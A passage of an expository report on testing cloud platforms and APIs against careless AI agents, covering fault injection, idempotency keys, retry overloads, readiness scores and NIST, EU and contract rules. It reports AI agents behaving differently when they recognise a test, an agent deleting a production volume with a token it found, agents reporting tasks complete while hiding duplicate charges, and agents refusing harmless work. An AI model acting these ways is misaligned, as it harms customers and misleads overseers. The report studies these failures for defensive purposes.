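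Both halves of a pair should also run at about the same time on the same equipment. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We may be flying blind’*, describes research at AWS in which network speed, server reliability and time limits moved agents' benchmark scores by 5 to 10 percentage points. An effect that large on the rate of loss would be larger than the difference between 5% and 1%. If the tester ran the old interface in March and the new one in June, faster servers might explain the apparent improvement.

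### How long a pass lasts

Changing the model can have an even bigger effect. Claude Opus 4.6, which ran the PocketOS agent, did harm on 52.8% of eligible V3AST-Bench tasks in Claude Code. Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released less than four months later, did harm on 20.9%. A provider that switched to the newer model while redesigning its API might credit the redesign with the whole improvement. To separate the two effects, the provider has to run the new model on the old interface as well. It can also keep an open-weight model on its own servers as a fixed client, since no outside company can update or retire that copy.

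A pass therefore applies only to the platform version, models, harnesses and default settings in the test. The provider should publish these along with the test date, and repeat the test whenever it changes a destructive operation or the powers of a default token, and when many customers start using a new model. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* similarly advises companies that use coding agents to run tests on a schedule and after every change to the agent's configuration, and to add a permanent test for each incident.

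If a provider compares its interface with the previous version every month at the usual 5% significance level, and nothing really changes, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. It should therefore repeat a surprising comparison before acting on it. This isn't necessary for a recorded data loss, because the tester can replay the calls and see whether the data disappears again. Scripts that replay the calls are cheap enough to run before every release.

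### When a good result misleads

Agents may recognise a test, which Feng and colleagues warn can bias the result in either direction. An agent that thinks it is in a safety test may become overly cautious, while one that thinks it is in a test of skill may take more risks to finish the job. Feng and colleagues remove obvious clues, such as the benchmark's name, and a platform tester should likewise avoid calling the invented company "Test Corp" or leaving its production database almost empty. An agent may still recognise the test, but the record of how the platform handled each call remains valid.

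Test results can also mislead about how often agents do harm. A tester who bases every task on a past accident will see far more trouble than customers do. Such tests help find weaknesses but don't predict how often those weaknesses cause losses. Feng and colleagues turned off the permission prompts in Claude Code and Codex, so their results don't apply to customers who keep the prompts on. The 20.9% for Opus 4.8 is the share of tasks on which at least one of four runs did harm, so the share of individual runs that did harm could be anywhere from 5.2% to 20.9%.

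The easiest mistake is to count a refusal to work as safety. An agent that gives up at once will never delete a database, and neither will one that is too weak to find the delete command. Feng and colleagues therefore give each risky task a "capability twin", a similar task without the trap. A model's safety score includes a task only if the model completes the twin in all four runs. Qwen3.5-4B did so for 51.9% of the tasks in Claude Code, so almost half of its tasks are excluded from its safety score. The method can't show whether a model failed a twin because it lacked the skill or because it refused harmless work, but it excludes the task in both cases.

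In the booking example, the twin would be a similar repair without the changed password. The tester should also include a legitimate deletion as a control, as in the Prisma test. If 300 risky runs end without a loss but the agent could complete the twin task for only 180 of them, the upper limit on the loss rate is about 1.7%, not 1%.

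## Injecting faults and heavy load

The agents in those tests worked on a platform that was running normally, but some careless mistakes happen only after something else has gone wrong. If a reply goes missing, an agent may pay a bill twice, and if a server slows down, thousands of agents may retry at once. To find out what its platform allows in these conditions, a provider has to create them on purpose.

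### How chaos engineering works

Chaos engineering means causing controlled faults in a system to see whether it keeps working as predicted. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which applies the idea to AI agents, traces it to the Simian Army, a set of tools at Netflix. The best known of these, Chaos Monkey, shut down randomly chosen servers during working hours. Netflix's engineers therefore had to build services that could lose any one server without viewers noticing.

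An experiment starts with a prediction about normal behaviour. A company that hosts databases might predict that if one of its ten API servers stops, fewer than 0.1% of requests will fail and no customer will lose data. The tester then stops one server and compares the result with the prediction. If more than 1% of requests fail, or another service starts to slow down, the tester restarts the server at once. A wrong prediction is the most useful result because it exposes a weakness while engineers are watching.

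Agents make such an experiment harder to contain. A script responds to an error in the way its author chose, but an agent may look for another way to finish its task. The PocketOS deletion began with a credential that didn't work. If a provider made its login service reject valid credentials for one minute, most scripts would fail or try again, but a few agents might search for other tokens, or delete something and recreate it. Because that damage could be permanent, the tester has to limit what the affected clients can reach as well as how long the fault lasts.

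Chaos experiments usually track error rates and response times, but neither would reveal a duplicate payment if both requests succeeded. The tester has to count the payments in the platform's records and compare that count with the number the tasks required. Agents vary from run to run, so each run with a fault needs a matching run without it, and the experiment needs as many pairs as any other live test.

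### What LIMBO tested

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) is the most detailed study of duplicates so far. It introduces LIMBO, a simulation of six services in which agents publish posts, charge customers, handle support tickets, send emails, edit data and deploy software. Li ran nine models from five companies in a simple harness, and also ran some of them in three production harnesses (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI). The study covers 25,930 episodes, each a single attempt at a task.

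LIMBO can inject twelve kinds of fault between the agent and a service. Four are explicit errors, such as "too many requests", after which the agent can be sure nothing happened. In most of the others, a timeout or a vague server error leaves the outcome uncertain. The service may have done nothing, finished the job, or finished half of a batch, or it may still be working. In the last kind, the agent receives an ordinary success message, but the network has delivered its request twice. LIMBO grades each episode from a ledger of what the services did, and counts a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

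The six strongest models did very well when only the reply was lost, and badly in two other situations.

| What the agent sees | What really happened | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The service did the job, but its reply was lost | 0.5% |
| Server error | The service did the job | 8% |
| Timeout | The service did the job 90 seconds after the agent sent the request | 56% |
| Success | The service did the job twice | 74% |

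These models usually checked whether the first request had worked before sending another. That check is enough to prevent a duplicate if the job has finished, but not if it is still in progress. The two weaker models in the main comparison duplicated 18% of jobs when the reply was lost and 47% when the server returned a misleading error.

Every task ended with an instruction to do each action exactly once, which real users rarely write. When Li removed that instruction for six of the models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a check could resolve, and from 58% to 71% for requests still in progress. So the figures in the table may be too low for everyday instructions.

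LIMBO put a fault into each of these episodes, so these figures are not estimates of how often duplicates happen in everyday use. If a platform received 10 million writes a day from agents and one in 100,000 finished late, it would have 100 late writes a day. At the rate in the table, 56 of them would produce duplicates. A provider can find its own rate of late writes in its logs.

### A late payment, second by second

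In the earlier $40 payment example, an agent could resolve a timeout by checking the list of recent charges. The following timeline shows how that check can fail. The platform finishes the first request after 90 seconds, as in LIMBO, and the other times are illustrative.

| Second | Event | Total charged without a key | Total charged with a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent asks the platform to charge $40 | $0 | $0 |
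| 30 | The request times out while the platform is still working on it | $0 | $0 |
| 35 | The agent checks the recent charges and finds none | $0 | $0 |
| 40 | The agent sends the request again, and the platform charges $40 | $40 | $40 |
| 45 | The agent reports success | $40 | $40 |
| 90 | The platform reaches the end of the first request | $80 | $40 |

In the last column, the agent attached the same idempotency key to both requests. When the platform reaches the end of the first request, it finds that it has already carried out a request with that key, so it doesn't charge the customer again.

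Without a key, the agent did nothing careless, and its report at second 45 was correct at the time. In LIMBO, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes where they had caused a duplicate, and in 80% they also listed nothing as uncertain. A customer who relies on the agent's report would have no reason to look for a second charge.

Waiting longer before the check often fails too. All 123 LIMBO agents that waited at least a minute before repeating a late request caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them used services whose search results lag. Suppose an email service's search runs 120 seconds behind, and an agent's request times out at second 30. If the agent waits 120 seconds and searches at second 150, it won't find an email sent at second 90, which won't appear until second 210.

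### Why checking can't solve the problem

Li proves that no amount of checking can fully prevent these duplicates unless the agent knows how long a request can take. The proof compares a case where the platform never received the payment request with one where it received the request and is still processing it. In both cases, the agent sees a timeout and then an empty list of charges.

Suppose the agent always completes the task in the first case within five minutes of the timeout. It can do this only by sending the request again. Since the agent can act only on what it sees, it must also resend the request in the second case. If the platform then finishes the original request after more than five minutes, the customer pays twice.

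In Li's notation, the agent completes the task within time T, the original request takes effect δ after the timeout, and the list of charges lags by λ. A duplicate is certain whenever

δ > T + λ.

A more patient agent has a larger T, but a slow enough request will still make it fail. The agent can avoid this only by giving up the guarantee that it will finish the task without help, for instance by stopping to ask a person. Among the LIMBO agents that never repeated a late request, 99% got exactly one result.

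The second proof shows that keys are sufficient. Suppose a platform carries out the request for each key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. The agent keeps sending its request with the same key until it gets an answer. Because every copy has the same key, at most one can take effect, even if some arrive late or twice. The agent stops only when it has an answer, so at least one has taken effect. The customer therefore pays exactly once. For a batch of changes, the platform must also resume from where it was interrupted.

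Both proofs depend on their assumptions. A platform that deletes keys after 24 hours doesn't meet the conditions of the second proof if a request can wait in a queue for 25 hours. A platform also fails to meet them if it checks for a key and records it in two separate steps, because two copies of a request arriving at the same moment could both pass the check.

The first proof also suggests a remedy for services that can't add keys. A provider could promise to discard any request it hasn't carried out within 60 seconds. An agent could then wait 60 seconds plus the lag, check once, and safely try again. In LIMBO, when late requests always took 90 seconds, software that waited 120 seconds before checking raised exactly-once success from 39% to 99%. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, a one-hour wait achieved only 84%, and the average episode took about 50 minutes. With keys available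 on every write, agents achieved 92% in under a minute.

### When the model decides and when the platform does

Li used a statistical model to estimate how much each part of the set-up explained the differences between episodes. The "contract" is what the service offers its clients, such as whether it accepts keys and whether clients can look up what happened.

| Type of fault | Share of explained variance due to the AI model | Share due to the contract |
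|---|---|---|
| An immediate check reveals what happened | 53% | 30% |
| An immediate check can't reveal it | 8% | 81% |

The best remedy is a more careful model for the first type of fault and a better interface for the second. But the percentages depend on what Li compared. In the experiment with production harnesses, which used only strong models, the model's share for the first type fell to 39% because those models behaved much alike. Li also decided to separate the two types of fault after seeing how the planned analysis mixed them, so another study needs to confirm the exact split.

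The choice of model still makes some difference when a request is in progress. GPT-6 Astra caused duplicates in 25% of those episodes, compared with 46% to 72% for the other strong models. But when the network delivered a request twice, Astra caused as many duplicates as almost every other model, because it received a success message and had no reason to act differently.

The choice of harness mattered very little, but exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50% when Li added a common client software feature that retries failed requests without notifying the model. The software created the duplicate before the model could check anything. A provider that publishes its own client library should therefore test it along with the API and make sure it retries a write only with the original key.

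Agents caused fewer duplicates on services where they couldn't look up the outcome (13%) than on services where they could (about 30%). When they couldn't check, they usually asked a simulated operator, who always knew the answer, but when they could, they trusted an out-of-date result. A provider that offers a list of recent operations should therefore state how far behind the list is, and preferably include requests still in progress.

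### Adding idempotency keys

In LIMBO's standard version, only the payment service and one social network accepted keys. Li then made every write that could cause a duplicate accept a key, and changed nothing else. Duplicates occurred in 4% of episodes with a fault, down from 28%. Agents attached a key in 98% of episodes without special instructions, apparently because the tool descriptions mentioned keys.

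The remaining duplicates came from agents that misused the keys. Some sent the first request without a key and added one only when they retried. Two created a new key for the second attempt, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one. None of the 432 late requests that agents repeated with the original key produced a duplicate.

A provider could therefore require a key on every write that isn't safe to repeat, such as a payment. This would break some existing scripts, so the requirement may have to start with a new version of the API. If the platform itself duplicates a request after receiving it, the provider can prevent this without the client's help by giving each incoming request its own identifier.

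Idempotency keys prevent duplicate actions but don't show whether an action happened. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, replayed saved model outputs through software that crashed at chosen moments. When the software used keys and kept a local record of each action, but didn't check the target system after a crash, it caused no duplicates. However, in all 100 cases where the crash came just after the action, it couldn't determine whether the action had happened. An agent that crashes may never resend its request, so the agent's owner needs to be able to look up the result by the request's key.

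A provider can test its own keys with a scripted client and a proxy. The proxy is a program that sits between the client and a copy of the platform and can hold, drop or duplicate messages.

| What the tester does | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|
| Drops the reply and resends the request with the same key | One charge, and the original result in reply |
| Delays the first request until after the second, with the same key on both | One charge |
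| Delivers two copies with the same key at the same moment | One charge |
| Resends the same key with a different amount | An error and no second charge |
| Sends a charge without a key | An error, if the API requires keys |
| Stops the client after the charge and looks up the key | A clear statement that the charge went through |

The tester should also stop one of the platform's servers halfway through a charge, because a test with a healthy server may not show whether the platform saves the key and the charge together.

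### Two other fault-injection benchmarks

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) runs each task twice, once normally and once with a fault. It measures recovery only on tasks that the agent can complete without the fault, so that inability to do a task isn't counted as failure to recover. In the main study, agents completed 84% of the normal runs. When the reply to a successful change went missing, they recovered in 47% of the tasks they could otherwise do.

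Most of UndoBench varies the recovery method and keeps the simulated services the same, so it tests the agent and the retry software around it. In the one part that tests the effect of the platform, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered in 33% of cases when the client sent keys but only some services recognised them, and in 97% when every service did. LIMBO and UndoBench therefore both show that a key is useful only if the platform enforces it.

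UndoBench also shows that keys don't help when a fault strikes halfway through a change with several parts, such as creating a group of database tables. In the four tasks of this kind, no run recovered with either plain retries or keys. Checking before each retry raised recovery to 26%, all in a deployment task where the agent could see which part had finished. In another task, a lock file left by the interrupted operation blocked every further attempt. A platform can prevent this kind of failure by undoing a half-finished change automatically, or by showing what remains and offering a way to complete it.

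*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) describes MCP-Injector, a tool that sits between an agent and an MCP server and returns errors, delays or garbled results. It tests only the agent and its framework. Across 1,350 runs with two open models, average task-completion scores fell from 8.1 to 3.2 out of 10 when these faults were injected. The larger model handled the faults no better than the smaller one. An AI judge graded the runs, and the scores don't include a count of duplicate actions, so a provider can't use them to judge whether its own API is safe.

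Iannillo and colleagues' method of choosing faults is more useful to a provider. They analysed 57,240 discussions from the public code repositories of MCP servers and matched the mix of faults to the problems reported there. About 71% of the faults were explicit errors, and 91% were permanent, meaning they would continue until somebody fixed the cause. People are more likely to report a problem that keeps happening, so lost replies are probably more common in practice than in these discussions. Still, a provider should test what agents do when an error persists.

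Some benchmarks could also teach agents to repeat calls when it isn't safe. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use *BENCH2ROBUST* for training as well as testing. In it, a timeout always means that the tool did nothing, so repeating the call can't cause a duplicate. An agent trained this way could assume that repeating a payment after a timeout is safe, which is another reason for a platform not to rely on its clients' recovery skills.

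### How retries multiply

Retries can also overload a platform. Suppose an agent calls a tool, the agent's framework passes the call to a client library, and the library sends it to the platform. If each of the three layers tries up to three times, one failed task can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls, even though each layer's limit looks reasonable to the person who set it.

Some frameworks already include such a layer. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) mentions a plugin for Google's Agent Development Kit that retries a failed tool up to three times, for four attempts in total. Three layers with four attempts each could make 64 calls. The earlier figure of 27 is a maximum, however, because the model doesn't always use all its attempts. In the same study, five of six open models repeated a call at most 37% of the time after a temporary error.

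If a share p of calls fails, independently of each other, and every layer uses all its attempts, the average number of calls per task is

(1 − p²⁷) / (1 − p).

| Share of calls that fail | Average calls per task |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 |
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 9.4 |
| 100% | 27 |

Retries add very little load to a healthy platform, so a test that injects only an occasional error won't show how dangerous they can be. Suppose a platform can handle 10,000 calls a second and normally receives 6,000. If it fails completely, the same tasks, with retries, could produce up to 162,000 calls a second. Even after engineers repair the original fault, the retries alone could keep the platform down.

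One defence is a retry budget, which limits retries to a share of normal traffic. With a budget of 10%, those 6,000 calls a second could grow to only 6,600. A provider can build this limit into its client library, but it can't make every agent use that library. So the provider also needs a circuit breaker, which automatically blocks or slows incoming work when part of the platform shows signs of strain.

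### Strain on GitHub in 2026

GitHub's outage on 17 August 2026 shows how retries can worsen an overload. A traffic peak overloaded one of its data centres, and a component that should have expanded to handle more connections did not. According to Techzine's *GitHub outage escalates due to a bug in VS Code*, the code editor VS Code then retried failed requests to the service that issues access tokens for Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant. Traffic to that service rose from 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000.

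The outage lasted more than seven and a half hours (GitHub, 2026). Engineers had to block some requests, reduce retries and let traffic back in gradually. The extra requests came from a bug in ordinary software, not from an AI model's decision to retry. But the same software connects many users to an AI agent, and a platform can't tell from a flood of requests whether a model or a bug caused it. A provider could have looked for this problem by making the token service fail for a few test editors and counting their requests.

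On 26 August, a burst of events overloaded a shared database behind GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs for developers. GitHub admitted that its shared systems had not kept up with the growth of Actions and that it had no automatic circuit breaker for this database. Engineers had to slow the incoming work by hand, and at first they didn't slow it enough.

Agents account for much of the growth in GitHub's traffic. In April, GitHub said it had started a plan in October 2025 to increase its capacity tenfold, but had realised by February that it needed to design for thirty times its current scale. It named the rapid growth of development with agents as the main reason. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents drafted over 40% of the proposed code changes on GitHub that September, up from 17% in March. The number of such changes grew about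 sixfold.

This is good evidence that agents strain the platform, but it doesn't show that they caused any particular outage. GitHub's April post also described two recent incidents, one caused by a fault in how it merged code and the other probably caused by an attack. GitHub was also moving its systems to Microsoft's cloud, which may have made them more fragile. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* asks in its headline why the load from AI broke GitHub and not other vendors. The unusual amount of agent traffic GitHub receives may be part of the reason, but its shared databases and missing safeguards clearly contributed.

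### Protecting other customers

A mistaken deletion usually harms only the customer whose agent made it, but an overload can harm other customers too because they share the platform. If one customer of the platform in the earlier example normally sends 400 calls a second, a 27-fold increase would bring that to 10,800, which is more than the platform can handle from all its customers combined.

A rate limit of 1,000 calls a second for each customer would keep the total at 6,600 calls a second. The limit has to cover the customer's whole account, because a customer might run 20 agents, each with its own token. When the platform refuses a call, it should state that it did nothing and how long to wait before retrying. Agents handle such messages well. In LIMBO, clear errors like this led to duplicates in only 0.4% of episodes. The waiting times should vary randomly, or all the clients will retry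 in the same second.

Most rate limits won't stop a slow and expensive mistake, such as the runaway program that made 2.3 million calls in a weekend. A spending cap would, but only if the platform measures spending quickly. That program cost nearly $1,000 an hour, so a $500 cap that relied on hour-old billing data could allow almost $1,500 of spending.

The tester should also check what happens when a customer reaches the spending cap. A platform that shuts down the customer's production website, or deletes a database because of an unpaid bill, limits spending but causes a different accident. It would be safer to refuse new purchases, keep existing data, and warn the owner well before the limit.

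To test this, the provider can create two customers in a copy of the platform. One runs a normal workload, and the other runs a client that retries every error as fast as it can. The platform passes if the first customer's error rate and response times stay close to normal and the second customer's spending stops at the cap. The provider should then make a shared service fail for five minutes, repair it, and check whether the platform recovers while the second customer's client is still retrying.

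### Production or a copy?

Chaos engineers often test in production. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of faults in teams of AI agents, includes this in its description of chaos engineering. This makes sense because a copy rarely has the same traffic, settings and scale. On 17 August, GitHub's component failed to expand because its settings were based on the load of a different program. A copy with a tenth of the traffic might never have reached that limit.

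However, a provider should never drop the reply to a customer's real payment to see what the customer's agent does. The agent might pay twice, and the provider could learn the same thing from a copy of the system. The same applies to deletions, outgoing messages and changes to access. The provider should also use a copy to test credential errors if live agents would otherwise see them, because nobody can predict what those agents would try next.

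Production is suitable for faults that the provider can stop immediately and that leave no lasting effect on customers' data. For example, GitHub (2026) wrote in its June availability report that it was testing, on 5% of its real traffic, a way to drop low-priority database queries under stress. A provider can also run destructive tests in production with its own test accounts and invented data, if the faults can't spread to anyone else.

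Each experiment should pass in a copy before it moves to production. In production, the provider can start with 1% of traffic at a quiet time and have software stop the test if a limit is crossed, such as twice the normal error rate for any customer outside the test. The provider should also keep checking for duplicates after the fault ends, because in LIMBO's slowest cases a request took effect two hours late, long after a tester watching only the error rate would have stopped monitoring.

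## Agent-readiness scores, standards and law

Providers that run these tests need to report the results in a way that lets customers compare platforms. Several scores, standards and laws already deal with software that agents use. None covers all of the tests, but some require parts of them, often in rules written before AI agents existed.

### What Cloudflare's score measures

Agent readiness is how well a site or API supports AI agents. In April 2026 Cloudflare launched a free scanner that measures it. Given a site's address, the scanner requests certain files and headers and scores the site out of 100. Jesus and Morrison describe four categories of checks.

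| Category | What the scanner looks for | Possible benefit with a careless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Discoverability | A `robots.txt` file (rules for automated visitors), a map of the site, and links to other resources in the headers | The agent finds the current documentation |
| Content | A plain-text version of each page for programs that request one | The agent can read the whole page |
| Access rules | Rules for AI crawlers, and whether AI companies may train on the content | None, because these rules concern reading |
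| APIs and sign-in | A list of APIs, a description of the MCP server, instructions for agents, and files that show where to sign in | The agent uses the MCP server and a sign-in that its user approves |

The scanner also looks for three shopping protocols, which don't affect the score.

The sign-in check is the scanner's most relevant check for safety. Some people give an agent a browser where they are already logged in, because the agent has no other way to get access. If a site publishes the sign-in files, the agent can instead send its user to a page to approve its access. The scanner checks that the files exist, but not whether the user can approve access to domain settings without also allowing the agent to delete databases.

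The scanner also doesn't delete anything and try to restore it, or send a payment twice. Even if Railway had passed every check on the day of the PocketOS accident, its API would still have deleted the volume with no undo window, and adding the window a week later would not have changed the score.

Cloudflare designed the score to help agents find and read information, and there is some evidence that this works. In the company's own test, an agent answering technical questions used 31% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) with Cloudflare's documentation than it averaged with other large sites, and reached the correct answer 66% faster. Clear documentation may also prevent agents from making some guesses. But customers may mistake "agent-ready" for "safe to use with agents".

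Cloudflare also scanned the 200,000 most visited domains, after removing ad servers and other sites that agents have little reason to visit. It found `robots.txt` on 78% of them, but most of these files were written for search engines. Only 4% stated preferences about AI use, and 3.9% offered plain-text pages. Fewer than 15 sites had either a standard list of APIs or a description of an MCP server. Many more sites than that have APIs, so the last figure reflects how new these two files are and doesn't measure how many platforms agents can control.

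The score is also easy to game. API Evangelist (2026), a site about APIs, scored 83 after passing ten of the twelve checks that counted. It failed the two sign-in checks because everything on the site is public. Its author refused to publish files describing a sign-in system that doesn't exist, which a score of 100 would have required. The site passed another check even though the scanner found no valid fields in any of its three sets of instructions for agents. A safety score that only checked for files would have the same weakness.

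### Scoring what agents can do

*Agent-Callable Feature Coverage* (Peng, 2026) proposes a measure that includes some safety features. Peng listed 1,299 tasks that people can do with 30 software products, such as exporting a video or refunding a customer, and scored each from 0 to 3 on three scales. Accessibility (A) measures whether an agent can do the task through an official interface such as an API. Discoverability (D) measures whether the agent can find and understand the instructions, and controllability (C) measures whether it can act safely.

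A capability scores 0 for controllability if the only protection is a basic login, and 1 if credentials can have a limited scope. It scores 2 if the interface also labels operations by risk, and 3 if there are human confirmations, recovery procedures and audit trails. Idempotency is part of the top level of accessibility. So the written criteria give credit for undo and safe retries.

The score for a whole product is the average of

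(A + D + C) / 9

over its capabilities. The median was 0.55. GitHub had the highest score, 0.79, followed by Stripe with 0.77, and the video editor CapCut had the lowest, 0.04. Controllability was the weakest of the three scales. Only 11.7% of the capabilities that agents could use at all scored 3 for it.

The formula can still give a dangerous platform a good score. A platform with perfect documentation and no safety controls would score (3 + 3 + 0) / 9 = 0.67, well above the median, if agents could use every feature. Peng also considers a stricter formula, A + min(A, D) + min(A, D, C), which gives less credit for safety features that an agent can't find. But it gives this platform the same 6 points out of 9.

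Averaging also hides individual dangers. If a provider removed every safety control from the delete operation of a product with 40 capabilities, the product's score would fall by at most 3 / (9 × 40), or less than 0.01. The provider could even raise the score by adding an unprotected API call that deletes something people could previously delete only in the dashboard.

Peng calls this problem "under-governance". In one test, an agent restored an old version of a page with ordinary editing calls, although the product offered a restore feature only on screen. Peng rightly concludes that providers shouldn't rely on the dashboard as a safety barrier, but the scoring formula doesn't reflect that conclusion.

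Peng scored the products from their documentation, without trying the recovery procedures, and published the evidence for each score. In a separate experiment on ten products, an agent completed 56 of 58 tasks with full documentation and 50 with only a list of endpoints. No similar experiment tested controllability, so nobody knows whether a higher controllability score means fewer accidents. The scales also don't cover how products behave under heavy load, and GitHub ranked first in the same year that overloads disrupted its service.

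Postman, which makes tools for building and testing APIs, includes an "AI Readiness" category in its API assessment. Peng mentions this and Cloudflare's score as early industry efforts to measure readiness for agents, and knows of no earlier peer-reviewed framework that scores each capability separately.

### American standards for agents

The US government's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has several projects on agents. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), announced in February, promises voluntary guidelines, support for common protocols, and research into how agents prove their identity. It also mentions security evaluations that could help consumers compare products. Those evaluations could one day cover platforms, but the announcement doesn't mention testing platforms against careless clients.

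The most advanced project concerns identity and permissions. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how companies should identify their agents, limit what they can do, and link each action to a responsible person. They also asked how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. They didn't ask about undo windows or repeated requests.

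The project begins with companies' own agents and leaves out "external agents from untrusted sources". That is a sensible place to start, because a company can see and control its own agents. But a cloud host has to deal with its customers' agents, and PocketOS's agent was external to Railway.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper received more than 600 formal responses, and NIST plans a demonstration. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE), still lists it as collecting comments. (The NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which US agencies have had to write instead of "artificial intelligence" since an executive order in September 2026.) *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued NIST's series of posts on the subject in October.

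An earlier post in the series, NIST's *Back to the Future*, describes much of what went wrong at PocketOS. It warns companies about keys with broad access, credentials left in configuration files, and agents that delete whole datasets. One remedy it discusses is Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth that lets a client request permission for a particular action on a particular resource, such as adding a web domain to one project, rather than general access. The post is addressed to companies that use agents, but they can use this extension only if their platform supports it, so some can't follow the advice until their providers add that support.

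NIST is also planning control overlays, which select and adapt security measures from its main catalogue for a particular use. The catalogue already covers backups, recovery and minimal access, so an overlay for agents could include many of the protections a platform needs. But as of 20 October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed the two agent overlays only as proposals. The only available draft was an outline for predictive AI rather than agents.

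The newest official guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), covers accidents during training and testing. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break its operator's limits. The PocketOS deletion probably fits that definition. But the ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

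None of this NIST work is binding, but the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that NIST's frameworks often influence what large buyers and financial regulators expect. If an overlay called for proof that customers can reverse an agent's deletions, cloud hosts would have a commercial reason to provide it.

### Industry schemes and who has to act

AIUC-1 is a certification scheme from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for AI agents. It includes third-party tests of whether an agent makes unsafe tool calls. The company that builds or sells the agent applies for the certificate, so AIUC-1 is closer to a model evaluation than a platform evaluation. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, also works on the design of agent systems and published version 1.0 of *Agentic Identity and Access Management* in March 2026.

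OWASP has separate lists of risks for agents and for APIs. The agent list, published in December 2025, is mainly for people who build agents and includes tool misuse and excessive privileges. The API list is for providers. Its 2023 version includes forgotten endpoints and APIs that let a client use unlimited resources. Limits on resource use could help prevent runaway loops.

The Cloud Security Alliance publishes controls for cloud services, which include backing up data and checking that it can be restored. Providers can publish their own answers in the organisation's public registry or pay for an outside audit. The controls divide some duties between the provider and the customer.

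| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | Who mainly has to act |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's agent identity project | Collecting comments, with a demonstration planned | Companies that use agents |
| NIST's overlays for agents | Proposed | Organisations that use agents |
| US practices for agent incidents | Published, voluntary | Organisations that train or test agents |
| AIUC-1 | In use | The agent's maker or seller |
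| OWASP's agent list | Published, voluntary | The agent's maker |
| OWASP's API list | Published, voluntary | The platform |
| Cloud Security Alliance's cloud controls | In use, voluntary | The platform and its customer |

The schemes written for agents mostly place duties on the agent's maker or user. The two that place duties on platforms began as general security guidance, and a provider could satisfy much of them without testing how its platform handles an authorised but mistaken call.

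### What European law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) requires manufacturers to sell digital products with a "secure by default configuration". As adopted, it applies in full from 11 December 2027, though duties to report certain security problems began on 11 September 2026. One of these duties concerns vulnerabilities that a malicious actor has exploited, a definition that excludes careless agents.

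The Act covers hardware and software products. It covers a cloud service only if a product needs the service to work and the product's manufacturer is responsible for the service. An ordinary database host therefore isn't covered merely because customers' apps depend on it. But many hosts also distribute a command-line program that can do very little without the host's API. Arguably, the program is a product and the API is covered too.

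Even then, it isn't clear that the Act would require an undo window. It requires products to protect stored data against changes the user hasn't authorised. Crane never authorised the deletion of PocketOS's volume, but it was made with a token that permitted it. The Act also requires products to let users remove their data permanently, which is another reason to offer immediate deletion as a separate operation.

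A separate cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive (2022/2555), generally covers medium-sized and larger cloud providers. They must manage risks to their systems and limit the effect of incidents on their customers, with measures that include backups and disaster recovery. This duty doesn't depend on an attack. But NIS2 leaves providers a lot of freedom in choosing their measures and doesn't specify which customer mistakes should be reversible.

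The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for damage from defective products without proving negligence. Software counts as a product, including software that people use over the internet. The damage can include lost or corrupted data, and a company can't exclude this liability by contract.

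However, only individuals can claim, and not for data they use for professional purposes. A European company in PocketOS's position would get nothing under the directive. The developer who lost a personal project's database through Prisma might have a claim if a similar loss happened in Europe after the directive applied, but would generally have to show that the product was defective. No court has decided whether a database service is defective because a mistaken command can permanently erase a database. According to the directive's introduction, there may be no financial loss if the victim can recover the data at no cost. A provider that offers a free undo window would therefore face less risk from such claims.

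The existing legal duty closest to a platform test is in Article 32 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. The article covers accidental loss of personal data as well as attacks. It applies both to the company that decides how to use the data and to a cloud host that stores it for that company. Where appropriate to the risk, both must be able to restore access to the data promptly after an incident and must have a process for "regularly testing, assessing and evaluating the effectiveness" of their security measures.

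Under the GDPR, a European host of a database of car-rental customers should already be able to explain how it tests recovery, because the database contains personal data. But the GDPR doesn't set an undo period or mention agents, and a host could argue that its customer had agreed to keep the backups. The duty also doesn't cover data that isn't about people, such as an inventory of spare parts.

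### What contracts leave to the customer

Most business customers have to rely on their contract for compensation. AWS calls the usual arrangement "shared responsibility", in which the provider secures the cloud and the customer secures what it puts there. AWS's standard agreement has long made customers responsible for configuring services properly and backing up their content. It also generally limits AWS's liability to the fees the customer paid for the affected service in the previous 12 months.

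With a similar limit, a customer paying $20 a month could recover at most $240. If it lost a database worth $10,000, it would bear more than 97% of the cost even if the provider accepted full blame. Such limits help keep prices low, since a host charging $20 a month couldn't insure every customer's business. But they also mean the provider saves little in compensation by preventing the loss.

A shared-responsibility contract determines who pays, but customers still need to know what they are responsible for. Large customers can ask about this before they sign, but small ones usually accept the standard terms. A published test result would give both the same information.

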